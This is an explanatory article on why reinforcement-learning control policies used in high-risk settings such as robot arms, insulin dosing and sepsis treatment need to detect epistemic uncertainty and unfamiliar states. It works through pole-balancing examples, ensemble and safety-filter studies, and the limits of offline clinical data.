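# Deploying reinforcement learning agents in high-risk environments: why they must identify uncertainty

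## How a learned control policy works, and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. The method has produced programs that play Go and chess at world-class level, and engineers also use it to control machines. A high average score is not enough when a wrong action can injure someone or destroy equipment. A trained program returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training, and its output normally doesn't show which inputs were unfamiliar.

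### The parts of a control problem

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and sends back a number, the *reward*. The rule that maps states to actions is the *policy*. Control engineers have older words for the same arrangement. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that they call the agent the "controller" and the environment the "plant", and that they minimise costs where others maximise rewards.

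In a standard teaching problem, for example, a pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. In the version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the state is four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the rate at which that angle is changing. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide gives a sample starting state of roughly 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015, which means that the cart is just off centre and drifting back, while the pole leans a little over one degree and is slowly tipping further. At each step the agent pushes left or right with a fixed force and earns a reward of 1. The attempt, or *episode*, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The sum of rewards over an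 episode is the *return*, so the highest possible return here is 500.

Nobody tells the agent which push was correct. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) stresses that this differs from ordinary supervised learning, where a person supplies the right answer for each example. The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. Early in training, the pole falls almost at once.

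A simulated pole can fall a million times without harm, but failures on a real crane or ventilator can be dangerous, so developers mostly train in one of two other ways. They build a simulation, train the agent there and transfer the finished policy to the machine, an approach that Jaeger and Geiger credit with several recent real-world successes. Or they train the agent from records of how people or earlier controllers ran the system, which is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Either way, the agent's experience is limited to the physics that programmers wrote into the simulation or the situations that earlier operators encountered.

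### Reacting and planning

In the *model-free* approach, a policy maps the state directly to an action. It might take four numbers describing the state and output "push left". In the *model-based* approach, as described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent first uses its data to estimate how the environment behaves, then runs a planning procedure on that estimate. A *dynamics model* is a learned predictor of the next state, given the current state and an action.

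*Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) describes a common form of planning. From the current state, the agent draws a large batch of candidate action sequences, such as "left, left, right, left, right". For each sequence, it uses the dynamics model to predict where the cart and pole would end up, and adds up the predicted rewards. It keeps the best few sequences, draws a new batch resembling them, and repeats this a set number of times. It then carries out only the first push of the best sequence, observes the result, and plans again from there.

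Planning usually needs fewer trials on the real system, which matters when trials are expensive. It also lets an engineer check each of the agent's predictions against the next observation. But a dynamics model is itself a learned function, and it too returns an answer for every input. If the pole is at an angle absent from its data, the model will still output four plausible-looking numbers.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

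*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference between the two kinds by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but no book would tell them how the coin will land.

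*Aleatoric* uncertainty, as in the coin example, comes from chance in the environment and remains no matter how much data the agent has. *Epistemic* uncertainty, as in the dictionary example, comes from a lack of knowledge, so more relevant data could reduce it.

One prediction can contain both kinds of uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the example of a stranger's coin, which may or may not be fair. After ten flips, an estimate of its chance of heads has a typical error of about 16 percentage points. After a thousand flips, the error is about 1.6 points, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of flips. This shrinking error is the epistemic part. The other part remains, because the next flip of a fair coin is as unpredictable after a thousand flips as after ten.

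In the simulated pole-balancing task, only the starting state is random. To add another source of chance, suppose the cart stands outdoors in gusty wind. The agent can learn how strong gusts tend to be and how often they come, but not when the next one will hit. This uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty can also come from missing data. Radic Webster and Flach deleted from their training data every case of the pole leaning more than 6 degrees to one side. The pole obeys the same physics at 7 degrees as at 5, so a push still has a definite effect, but the agent has no data on it. This uncertainty is epistemic, and some practice at those angles would remove most of it.

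More training reduces only epistemic uncertainty, and only when the data is relevant. Training longer is different from training on more varied data. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) states that an agent that trains longer on states from one environment should become more certain about states from that same environment. Another million episodes with the pole nearly upright teach the agent very little about a pole at 10 degrees. More data also cannot fix a badly chosen type of model. A designer who allows only straight-line relationships will not get a curved one by collecting more examples. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count this uncertainty as epistemic too, because the missing knowledge is about which kind of function fits the problem.

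The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on the sensors and on how the state is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding a new measurement can make irreducible uncertainty reducible. Without the two velocity readings, for example, the pole's motion looks partly random, since a pole at 3 degrees might be rising or falling. Restoring those readings removes most of the randomness.

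The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty matters when an agent can decline to act, wait, gather information or pass control to something else. An agent facing gusts should keep a margin, because waiting won't help it predict the next gust. If the problem is an unfamiliar lean, handing over control or collecting more data may solve it. When an agent has to act immediately and has no other option, the distinction may not matter, because a 50% chance of disaster is equally bad whichever kind of uncertainty it comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesian statisticians often argue this way.

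### Why an action probability does not measure knowledge

Many policies output a probability for each action instead of a single choice. The way these probabilities are calculated gives no reason to treat a high one as evidence that the agent's choice is well founded.

In a typical policy the network computes a score for each action, and a fixed formula converts the scores to probabilities. With two actions, if *d* is the score for "right" minus the score for "left", then

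P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/τ)),

where τ, the "temperature", is a setting the designer chooses. *Reinforcement Learning* gives worked values for τ = 1. Scores of 4.9 and 5.1 yield probabilities of 45% and 55%, and scores of 1 and 9 yield practically 0% and 100%. Raise τ to 10 and that last pair becomes 31% and 69%, although the agent has learned nothing and forgotten nothing. The formula has no term for how often the agent has been in the state.

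Suppose training produced a policy in which *d* rises by 1 for every degree the pole leans to the right, and the pole never leaned more than 2 degrees in training. At 2 degrees, the policy gives "right" a probability of 88%. At 5 degrees, which is outside its training data, it gives 99%. Pushing right may well be correct there, but the policy gets the 99% by extending the linear relationship between *d* and the angle beyond the data. It would output the same 99% if the cart's motor behaved quite differently at that angle.

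Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a general version of this result for classifiers built from the most common type of neural network. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, the outermost of which extend to infinity. Multiplying almost any input by a large enough number moves it onto one of those outer pieces, where the gap between the top score and the rest keeps widening as the input grows, and the probability of one class approaches 100%. The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It applies only partly to pole balancing, where the two velocities have no stated limit but the position and angle do. Charpentier and colleagues extend the result to two widely used reinforcement learning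 methods, PPO and A2C, whose standard policies are therefore overconfident in extreme states.

A low probability is an equally poor guide to the agent's uncertainty. When the pole is upright and motionless at the centre of the track, pushing left and pushing right are equally good, so even a policy trained on a billion episodes should give each a probability of 50%. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and adds that training often includes a bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the agent keeps experimenting, and that the size of this bonus affects the final probabilities. For robots with continuous actions, *Zero-Shot Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Simulation Trained Policies on Real-World Robots* (2021) likewise treats the spread of a policy's actions as a means of exploration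 that does not capture the agent's uncertainty about its state.

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, 2020) proposed recognising unfamiliar states by the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread over the actions. The method works with types of agent for which an earlier uncertainty-based method was not available. Bykovets and colleagues later tested the idea on four Atari video games, using scenes from advanced levels that their agents had never reached as the unfamiliar cases. They measured AUROC, the chance that a score ranks an abnormal case above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probability of the top action scored between 0.49 and 0.53, and entropy between 0.45 and 0.53. Neither was much better than guessing on these games, though four games are too few to show that entropy is useless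 everywhere.

### How an agent's own actions lead it into unfamiliar states

A situation is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike the situations the agent was trained on. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines the term more strictly, as any pair of state and action that did not occur in training. With continuous measurements, that definition would cover nearly everything, because two cart positions almost never agree to the last decimal. In practice, the term therefore describes how far a situation is from the training data.

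Which states are familiar to an agent also depends on how it learned. Bykovets and colleagues observe that an agent that learns from a fixed log can remain familiar with everything in the log, including the bad episodes. An agent that learns only from its own latest attempts is familiar with a much narrower range of states. As it improves, it stops visiting the states that its early mistakes led to, and the network gradually loses what it learned there. A pole-balancing agent trained this way may have met steep leans thousands of times in its first hour and still be unfamiliar with them by the end of training.

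Any learned system can receive unfamiliar inputs from outside, but a control policy can also cause them through its own actions. An image classifier's mistakes don't affect which image it sees next (in Jaeger and Geiger's terms, every episode has length one), but a pole-balancer that pushes the wrong way makes its next state worse. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings of an expert who always stays near the middle of the lane. One small error takes the car off-centre, where it has no examples to draw on, so it errs again and soon spins out of control.

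*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies this for policies that copy an expert. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and an episode lasts *T* steps. A classifier with the same error rate makes about *T*ε mistakes in *T* predictions, but the policy can make as many as *T*²ε, because an early mistake may lead to mistakes at every later step. For a 500-step episode and an error rate of one in a thousand, the classifier averages half a mistake, while the policy could average as many as 250. In the simple case where one mistake makes every later step bad, the policy averages about 107 bad steps out of 500, despite being 99.9% accurate on the expert's data. Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous, such as a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation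 Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which an initial error grows exponentially, by a factor of 17/16 per step, until it reaches a ceiling.

The remedy is to let the learner make its mistakes during training. In the procedure that Ross and colleagues propose, the policy runs, the expert supplies the right action for each state the policy reached, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. Ordinary reinforcement learning already does this to some extent, because the agent collects its own data and has to practise recovering from its own errors. But it practises only in its training environment. A real cart with a sticky wheel will respond to a familiar push in a way the simulator never produced, and a few such pushes can carry the pole to combinations of angle and speed that are absent from the training data.

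How much this matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Ross and colleagues' improved guarantee is *uT*ε, where *u* is the most harm a single wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a pole that has tipped to 5 degrees in the middle of the track, *u* is small because a competent controller can right it within a few steps. When the cart is at the very end of the track, *u* is large because one wrong push ends the episode before the expert can correct it.

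## Why a policy must recognise what it has not learned

Radic Webster and Flach open their paper with the claim that identifying uncertainty, and acting on it, is crucial for safe and trustworthy agents, especially in high-risk environments. The argument for that claim has five steps:

1. A policy acts in every state, familiar or not.
2. Deployment brings states that training missed.
3. Some errors are irreversible.
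4. People often cannot notice a problem in time.
5. So the system must detect its own ignorance and act on it.

The first four steps are factual claims that hold more firmly for some machines than for others. The conclusion also depends on two unlisted assumptions, that unfamiliar situations are often dangerous and that no simpler precaution would be enough.

### What happens outside the training data

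Few researchers dispute that a policy, by its design, produces an action for every input. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, note that it does so even when the agent has had too little training to determine a safe action. Haider, Roscher and Herd (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, call the result *silent failure*, in which the system keeps producing actions and gives no sign of uncertainty about its input. A designer can add a "stop" action, but the policy learns when to stop as it learns everything else, from situations it met in training.

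Second, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), full assurance would require exploring every pair of state and action and learning a policy that handles them all safely. Even for the pole on its cart, dividing each of the four readings into 100 intervals gives 100 million states and, with two possible actions, 200 million pairs. A robot that sees through a camera has far more.

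*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes two ways that training can miss a situation. The agent may reach a state it rarely or never met, such as a steep lean, or the environment may respond differently than it did in training, as when a wheel starts to stick. In the second case, every reading can look normal even though the agent's predictions are wrong.

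### Safe in training, dangerous in a new environment

In an early experiment, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested the second step on grids of 5 by 5 cells, each containing an agent, a goal and one cell of lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for touching the lava and 0 if it ran out of time after 50 steps. In the harder version, it saw only a 3-by-3 patch at a time and uncovered the map as it moved. The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 layouts, then tested them on new layouts with no further learning.

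Standard agents that performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts still walked into the lava on some new ones. For the harder version, the published chart of these catastrophes has an axis that runs up to 9% of test layouts. The lava looked and behaved the same in every layout, so the agents were failing to avoid a familiar danger in a new arrangement.

Two changes reduced the catastrophes without eliminating them. One was an *ensemble*, several models trained separately for the same task. Nine networks each estimated the value of every action, and the agent took the action with the best average. In one layout, following one of the networks alone would have taken the agent into the lava, but following the average kept it out. The other was a classifier that learned to recognise catastrophic actions and blocked them. When trained on more than 100 layouts, agents with the classifier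 solved fewer new layouts than standard agents, possibly because the classifier blocked too many actions.

The ensemble result is only indirect evidence for the argument. The agent never measured how much the nine networks disagreed, and it never stopped or asked for help, so the improvement may have come from averaging out individual mistakes. A longer version of the paper (2019) also tested similar methods in CoinRun, a platform video game, where they did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Disagreement within the ensemble did help predict a catastrophe shortly before it happened.

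Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested ensemble disagreement more directly. Their simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unprotected policy failed 41% of the time. A monitor that overrode the policy when it predicted a known kind of failure cut this to 30%. When the monitor also treated high ensemble disagreement as a failure to avoid, the rate fell to 20%. Compared with the unprotected policy, the arm then ran out of time in 8% of attempts instead of 1%, but its success rate rose from 58% to 72%.

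The gap between training and deployment also persists in methods designed for safety. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight algorithms that limit a safety cost during training. The agents recommended insulin doses and meals to simulated diabetes patients. Each agent trained on one patient and was then tested on nine others from the same group. The targets were blood glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

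On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients and missed both on the new ones. Their time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, or roughly two to three hours a day. The eighth did badly on both groups. The researchers trained on a single patient to imitate a shortage of patient data. This makes such a gap likely, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to how a system with broader training would perform. The results do show that meeting a safety limit in training does not guarantee meeting it elsewhere.

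### How small the risk has to be

The third step separates high-risk control from most other uses of machine learning. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, point out that a robot's failures are irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves the robot intact and able to continue. Some errors become irreversible well before the damage appears. For example, a CoinRun character that jumps towards a hazard cannot turn back in mid-air. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier blocks an action just before the danger but cannot help with an action that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps later.

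A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose success is worth 1, a catastrophe costs 1,000 and stopping is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, acting is better than stopping when

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 1,000 > 0, which means *p* < 1/1,001.

A policy that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 just misses that threshold. The threshold also depends on the penalty for stopping. If that penalty is 10, as it might be for a car braking in fast traffic, acting is better than stopping as long as the risk is below 11 in 1,001, or about 1.1%.

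Averaging risk across situations can obscure the few that are dangerous. Suppose 99% of situations are familiar and carry a risk of 1 in 100,000, while 1% are unfamiliar and carry a risk of 1 in 5. An agent that always acts loses about 1.01 per decision on average, while one that stops in every unfamiliar situation gains about 0.98. The alarm that detects unfamiliar situations need not be perfect. If it stops the agent in 5% of familiar situations and misses 10% of unfamiliar ones, the average gain is still 0.73. But if it misses half of the unfamiliar situations, the agent loses about 0.06 per decision.

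Small risks also accumulate. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per decision, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

The robot arm in Cao and Bansal's hardware tests makes 15 decisions a second, or 10,000 in about 11 minutes. To have a 99% chance of getting through that many without a failure, it would need a failure risk of about one in a million per decision. This assumes every decision carries the same independent risk. In practice, risk tends to cluster in particular situations, which makes recognising those situations more useful.

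The two calculations can lead to different decisions. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is well below 1 in 1,001, so acting is worthwhile by the first calculation. If the run ends at the first catastrophe, its expected total is about +5,700, even though 63% of runs end in one. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether 1,000 is the right penalty for the catastrophe. It may be for a dented crate, but few operators would accept a 63% chance of a death, whatever the successes were worth.

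### Why a supervisor may be too late

A supervisor can correct an error only if it is noticeable and there is enough time to respond. This may be impossible when a policy fails without warning or acts too quickly. If a person needs one second to see a problem and press a button, an arm making 15 decisions a second will have made 15 more by then. Software can also respond too late. In one of Cao and Bansal's simulations, a monitor that relied on an inaccurate model intervened only after a vase had tilted too far to recover.

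Slower processes give people more time to react, but the harm may begin before anyone can see it. Insulin keeps acting after a dose, and repeated doses add up, so a patient's glucose reading can look normal when a dangerous fall is already coming. If a process is slow and its symptoms appear early, though, an attentive operator with a stop button may be enough protection, in which case the fourth step does not hold.

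*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an automatic alarm may allow hazardous operation to continue if it misses a problem, while false alarms cause needless shutdowns or teach operators to ignore the alerts. An alarm must also trigger a safe response. A robot arm can usually freeze, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. The system therefore needs a *fallback*, such as a simpler controller or a person, to take over when the policy should not act. Theorists have proved that, under particular assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophe by asking for help.

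### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Radic Webster and Flach define unsafe regions as those where the agent lacks knowledge, so nobody has to list the dangers in advance. But familiarity and safety are different properties, and a region can be familiar or unfamiliar and, in either case, safe or dangerous.

| Case | Example with the pole and cart | What an uncertainty signal does |
|---|---|---|
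| Familiar and safe | The pole is upright in the middle of the track | Stays low, correctly |
| Familiar and dangerous | The cart is at the end of the track, where it failed many times in training | Stays low, so something else must catch the danger |
| Unfamiliar and safe | The pole leans 7 degrees to the side missing from the data, and a push can still right it | Rises, causing a false alarm |
| Unfamiliar and dangerous | A wheel sticks near the end of the track | Rises only if the model's inputs reveal the change |

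Disagreement between separately trained policies can be a misleading sign of uncertainty, even in familiar, safe situations. For example, the policies may disagree about which way to push an upright, motionless pole, even though either push works. Eilers and colleagues correct for this by comparing the disagreement with its level in the most similar familiar situation.

Familiar dangers need a different tool, such as a classifier for known hazards or a fixed limit. In the block-pulling task, Seo and colleagues also tested a monitor trained only on successful attempts, which therefore had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. With this monitor, the arm failed 28% of the time, close to the 30% for the monitor that covered only known failures. A monitor that covered both known and unfamiliar failures reduced the rate to 20%, which suggests that each approach caught failures the other missed.

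Caution can reduce an agent's performance when a state is unfamiliar but safe. In their experiment, Radic Webster and Flach counted every step in which the pole leaned more than 6 degrees to the side missing from the data, although an episode does not end until 12 degrees. Their agent spent less time in those positions and earned less reward. This shows that an agent can avoid unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show that avoiding them prevented any falls. The problem was more extreme when Cao and Bansal tested Seo and colleagues' method on a simulated arm placing a globe on a shelf. The method classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled. Haider and colleagues also found it difficult in practice to tell harmless unfamiliar events from potentially unsafe ones.

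The argument depends most on situations that are both unfamiliar and dangerous, and disagreement between models detects only some of them. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a simulated pusher that moves a T-shaped block, using an ensemble of three dynamics models that work from camera images. When they made the floor slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times its own. An alarm based on disagreement, set to go off in 5% of normal runs, went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

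The three models' predictions agreed on the slippery floor because all three models had learned to ignore how the block had been moving, which was the only information that would have revealed the change. On the training floor, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and the planned push were nearly enough to predict the next image. The study covers one task, and its models received much less training than the original system, but Cao and Bansal found a similar failure with a simulated car. The car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car crashed.

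An uncertainty signal is best suited to detecting states that look different from the training data. It may miss a familiar-looking state in which the physics has changed, and it does not by itself show whether an unfamiliar state is dangerous.

### Where the estimate should sit

The conclusion that "the system" must detect its ignorance leaves open whether the agent or a separate component should estimate uncertainty. An estimate inside the agent can influence its plans before it acts. A separate component is easier to test, and engineers can replace it without retraining the policy. Eilers and colleagues favour a separate component, with the estimate acting as an external observer within a documented safety case. The survey of out-of-distribution detection describes a similar "safety wrapper" that checks the system's observed behaviour against its learned behaviour.

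A separate module for estimating uncertainty is not necessarily independent of the model it checks. The ensemble that failed to react to the speeding car was a separate module, but in Seo and colleagues' design, such an ensemble learns from the same data as the dynamics model. Comparing each prediction with the sensor readings that followed worked better. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the fast zone in Cao and Bansal's test, and it roughly doubled on the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's. However, this check can detect a bad prediction only after the agent has acted on it. These results suggest that the information used to estimate uncertainty matters at least as much as whether a separate module produces the estimate.

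### Two rival answers

Some researchers would rather train agents on a wide range of conditions than have them detect unfamiliar ones. If a simulator varies the friction, loads and layouts widely enough, the agent meets far fewer unfamiliar conditions after deployment and can keep working where a cautious one would stop. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier gridworld experiments in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 environments. Broader training can also support caution. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) used varied simulations to teach agents to estimate risk, so that they could avoid potentially catastrophic actions in a new environment.

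The main objection to varying the training environment is that designers can vary only what they think of varying. Khan and Šiljak expect that training on several levels of friction would very likely solve their slippery-floor problem, but the next environment will differ in some other way. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky and Slor (2026) proved that, for one class of control problems, the best controller is in many cases more sensitive to changes in the task when it must also be safe. Safe behaviour may therefore be harder to generalise than competent behaviour.

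The other approach is to accept that the agent won't always recognise what it hasn't learned, and to limit the damage it can do. A cap on a robot arm's force applies whether or not the agent recognises its situation, and an engineer can check the cap without understanding the neural network. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), built-in constraints kept groups of simulated robots safe when there were more robots and obstacles than in training, while the comparison methods failed to stay safe as the number of robots grew.

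External limits on a policy work only for hazards someone has identified, and crude limits can do harm. Kwon and colleagues found that fixed rules for overriding insulin decisions often worsened glucose control, because a large correction for high glucose could overshoot and cause low glucose. A more flexible override, which predicted each patient's glucose before allowing a dose, raised time in the target glucose range by up to 14 percentage points. But its predictions came from a learned model, and the researchers warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make them wrong.

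## High-risk settings where learned controllers are used

Whether an agent should act or stop in an unfamiliar situation depends on what a mistake costs and what stopping costs. Both vary a great deal between a hospital ward, a motorway and a fusion machine. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. How severe is the worst harm that a wrong action can cause?
2. Can anyone undo that harm?
3. How much time is there to react between the first sign of trouble and the harm itself?
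4. Is there a safe stop, meaning an action (or no action at all) that leaves people and equipment unharmed?

A setting can be dangerous in some respects and safer in others. A warehouse robot arm can crush a hand and cause permanent injury before anyone has time to react, but it can usually stop safely.

Some reinforcement learning policies in these settings run in everyday service, some have had trials on real equipment, and many exist only in simulation or as calculations on past records. Krupani, Bryant and colleagues, who develop flight software at the drone maker General Atomics, write in *Uncertainty Uses in Reinforcement Learning Both Training and Deployment* (2025) that real-world use is still very limited, especially in safety-critical systems. They blame this partly on agents that ignore risk and uncertainty.

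### Drug dosing in intensive care

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that results from an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels, to keep blood flowing to the organs. The right dose for a patient is often unclear. The AI Clinician, a program from Imperial College London, recommends doses of both, and a doctor decides whether to follow the advice. According to the college's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, the program learned from the records of 96,000 American patients, using 48 variables such as age and vital signs.

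*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four ways a dose could do serious harm. Leaving very low blood pressure untreated can cause organ failure and death. Withholding fluids is dangerous when a patient has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid in circulation. The maximum vasopressor dose raises the risk of bleeding and stroke in someone whose blood pressure is already high, and giving fluid at the maximum rate harms a patient who has already accumulated too much.

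Two of these hazards are failures to treat, so there is no safe stop in the ordinary sense, because the patient still needs a dose when the software stops giving advice. Time is less of a problem. The AI Clinician works in four-hour steps, which gives a doctor time to question an odd recommendation. A nurse can also turn off an infusion within seconds, although this cannot reverse a stroke.

Across 984,269 decision points in hospital records, the researchers found that doctors had made one of the four hazardous choices 21,489 times and that the original AI Clinician would have made one 20,079 times. They then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors made. Many hazardous recommendations remained because a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. The definitions of these hazards are debatable,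 since doctors have no agreed threshold for low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues describe the original program as a proof of concept that was never meant to be used as it stood.

### Treatments that nobody tried

An agent that recommends sepsis treatment learns offline, from records that contain only the treatments doctors chose. It has to extrapolate from other patients to estimate the value of any dose a patient didn't receive, so the estimate is a guess.

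The guess for the dose it finally picks is likely to be too optimistic. Suppose a standard dose has a true survival rate of 70%, and thousands of patients have received it, so the agent's estimate is close to 70%. Suppose also that ten unusual doses each have a true survival rate of 60%, and that doctors gave each of them to only three patients. The chance that all three patients survived on a particular unusual dose is 0.6³, or about 22%. The chance that this happened for at least one of the ten is

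1 − (1 − 0.6³)^10 ≈ 0.91, or 91%.

An agent that only compares averages will almost always find an unusual dose with a perfect record and prefer it to the standard dose, even though the unusual dose is worse.

More data would correct that error, but not one that comes from the doctors' reasons for choosing a treatment. In the records that Festor and colleagues used, doctors gave no vasopressor and little or no fluid at 54% of the points where average blood pressure was below 55 mm Hg. The researchers suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. If so, some of those patients recovered because they were less ill, and an agent whose data don't show this could learn that withholding treatment is safe, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

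In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, a large study in JAMA, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tried to work around these problems. They asked when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first one. Their agent learned from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Each hour it chose whether to start vasopressin, and its reward combined survival with blood pressure, blood lactate, an organ failure score and the norepinephrine dose. The researchers then applied the learned rule to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

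The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of those patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock instead of 5) and at a lower norepinephrine dose (0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37). When doctors' choices matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after statistical adjustment (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

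The rule's recommendations also differed substantially from what doctors did. The rule recommended vasopressin for 8,884 patients, but only 3,186 received it, so at least 5,698 patients never got the drug despite the recommendation. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, the recommended and actual starting hours matched in just 14% of cases.

The researchers also estimated the reward the rule would have earned, by giving more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembled the rule's choices. This technique, *importance sampling*, becomes unreliable when few patients match, which can happen even if doctors usually agree with the rule. If a doctor has a 90% chance of agreeing in any given hour, and the hours are independent, the chance of full agreement over a day is 0.9^24, or about 8%. For the 628 California patients the researchers had set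 aside for testing, the rule's estimated advantage was 15 points of reward, but the confidence interval ran from −48 to 129.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, note that the study's data left out antibiotics, bacterial cultures and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. By their reading, an unrecorded factor linked by 46% to both treatment and outcome could explain the whole result. The link with lower mortality also lost statistical significance when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or weighted every part of the reward equally. Murray and colleagues compare the finding with randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs, in which the combined risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. A benefit as large as the study's would be surprising, though better timing could account for some of it.

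The learned rule may well still be right that many patients should get vasopressin sooner, and a randomised trial could test that. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes one such trial, VASSPR, which compares starting the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute with starting it at 0.4. The trial can show whether earlier treatment helps, but it doesn't test the learned rule, whose recommended starting point varies from patient to patient.

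### Showing a doctor which kind of uncertainty applies

In an earlier study, Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*, tried to attach two separate uncertainty estimates to each sepsis recommendation. A standard agent predicts one number for each action, the average return. Theirs predicts a range of possible returns in the form of *quantiles*, such as the value that the lowest 10% of returns fall below. It also makes these predictions under many plausible settings of the network's adjustable numbers. The two estimates are then

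epistemic = the average over quantiles of (the variance over settings)

aleatoric = the variance over quantiles of (the average over settings).

For a common type of patient, a network with three quantiles might predict returns of 20, 50 and 80 under one setting and 24, 54 and 84 under another. The settings differ by 4 on every quantile, which gives an epistemic variance of 4. Averaged over the settings, the quantiles are 22, 52 and 82, and their variance, the aleatoric part, is 600. For a rarer type of patient, the second setting might predict 60, 90 and 120 while the first still predicts 20, 50 and 80. The epistemic variance rises to 400, and the aleatoric part stays at 600.

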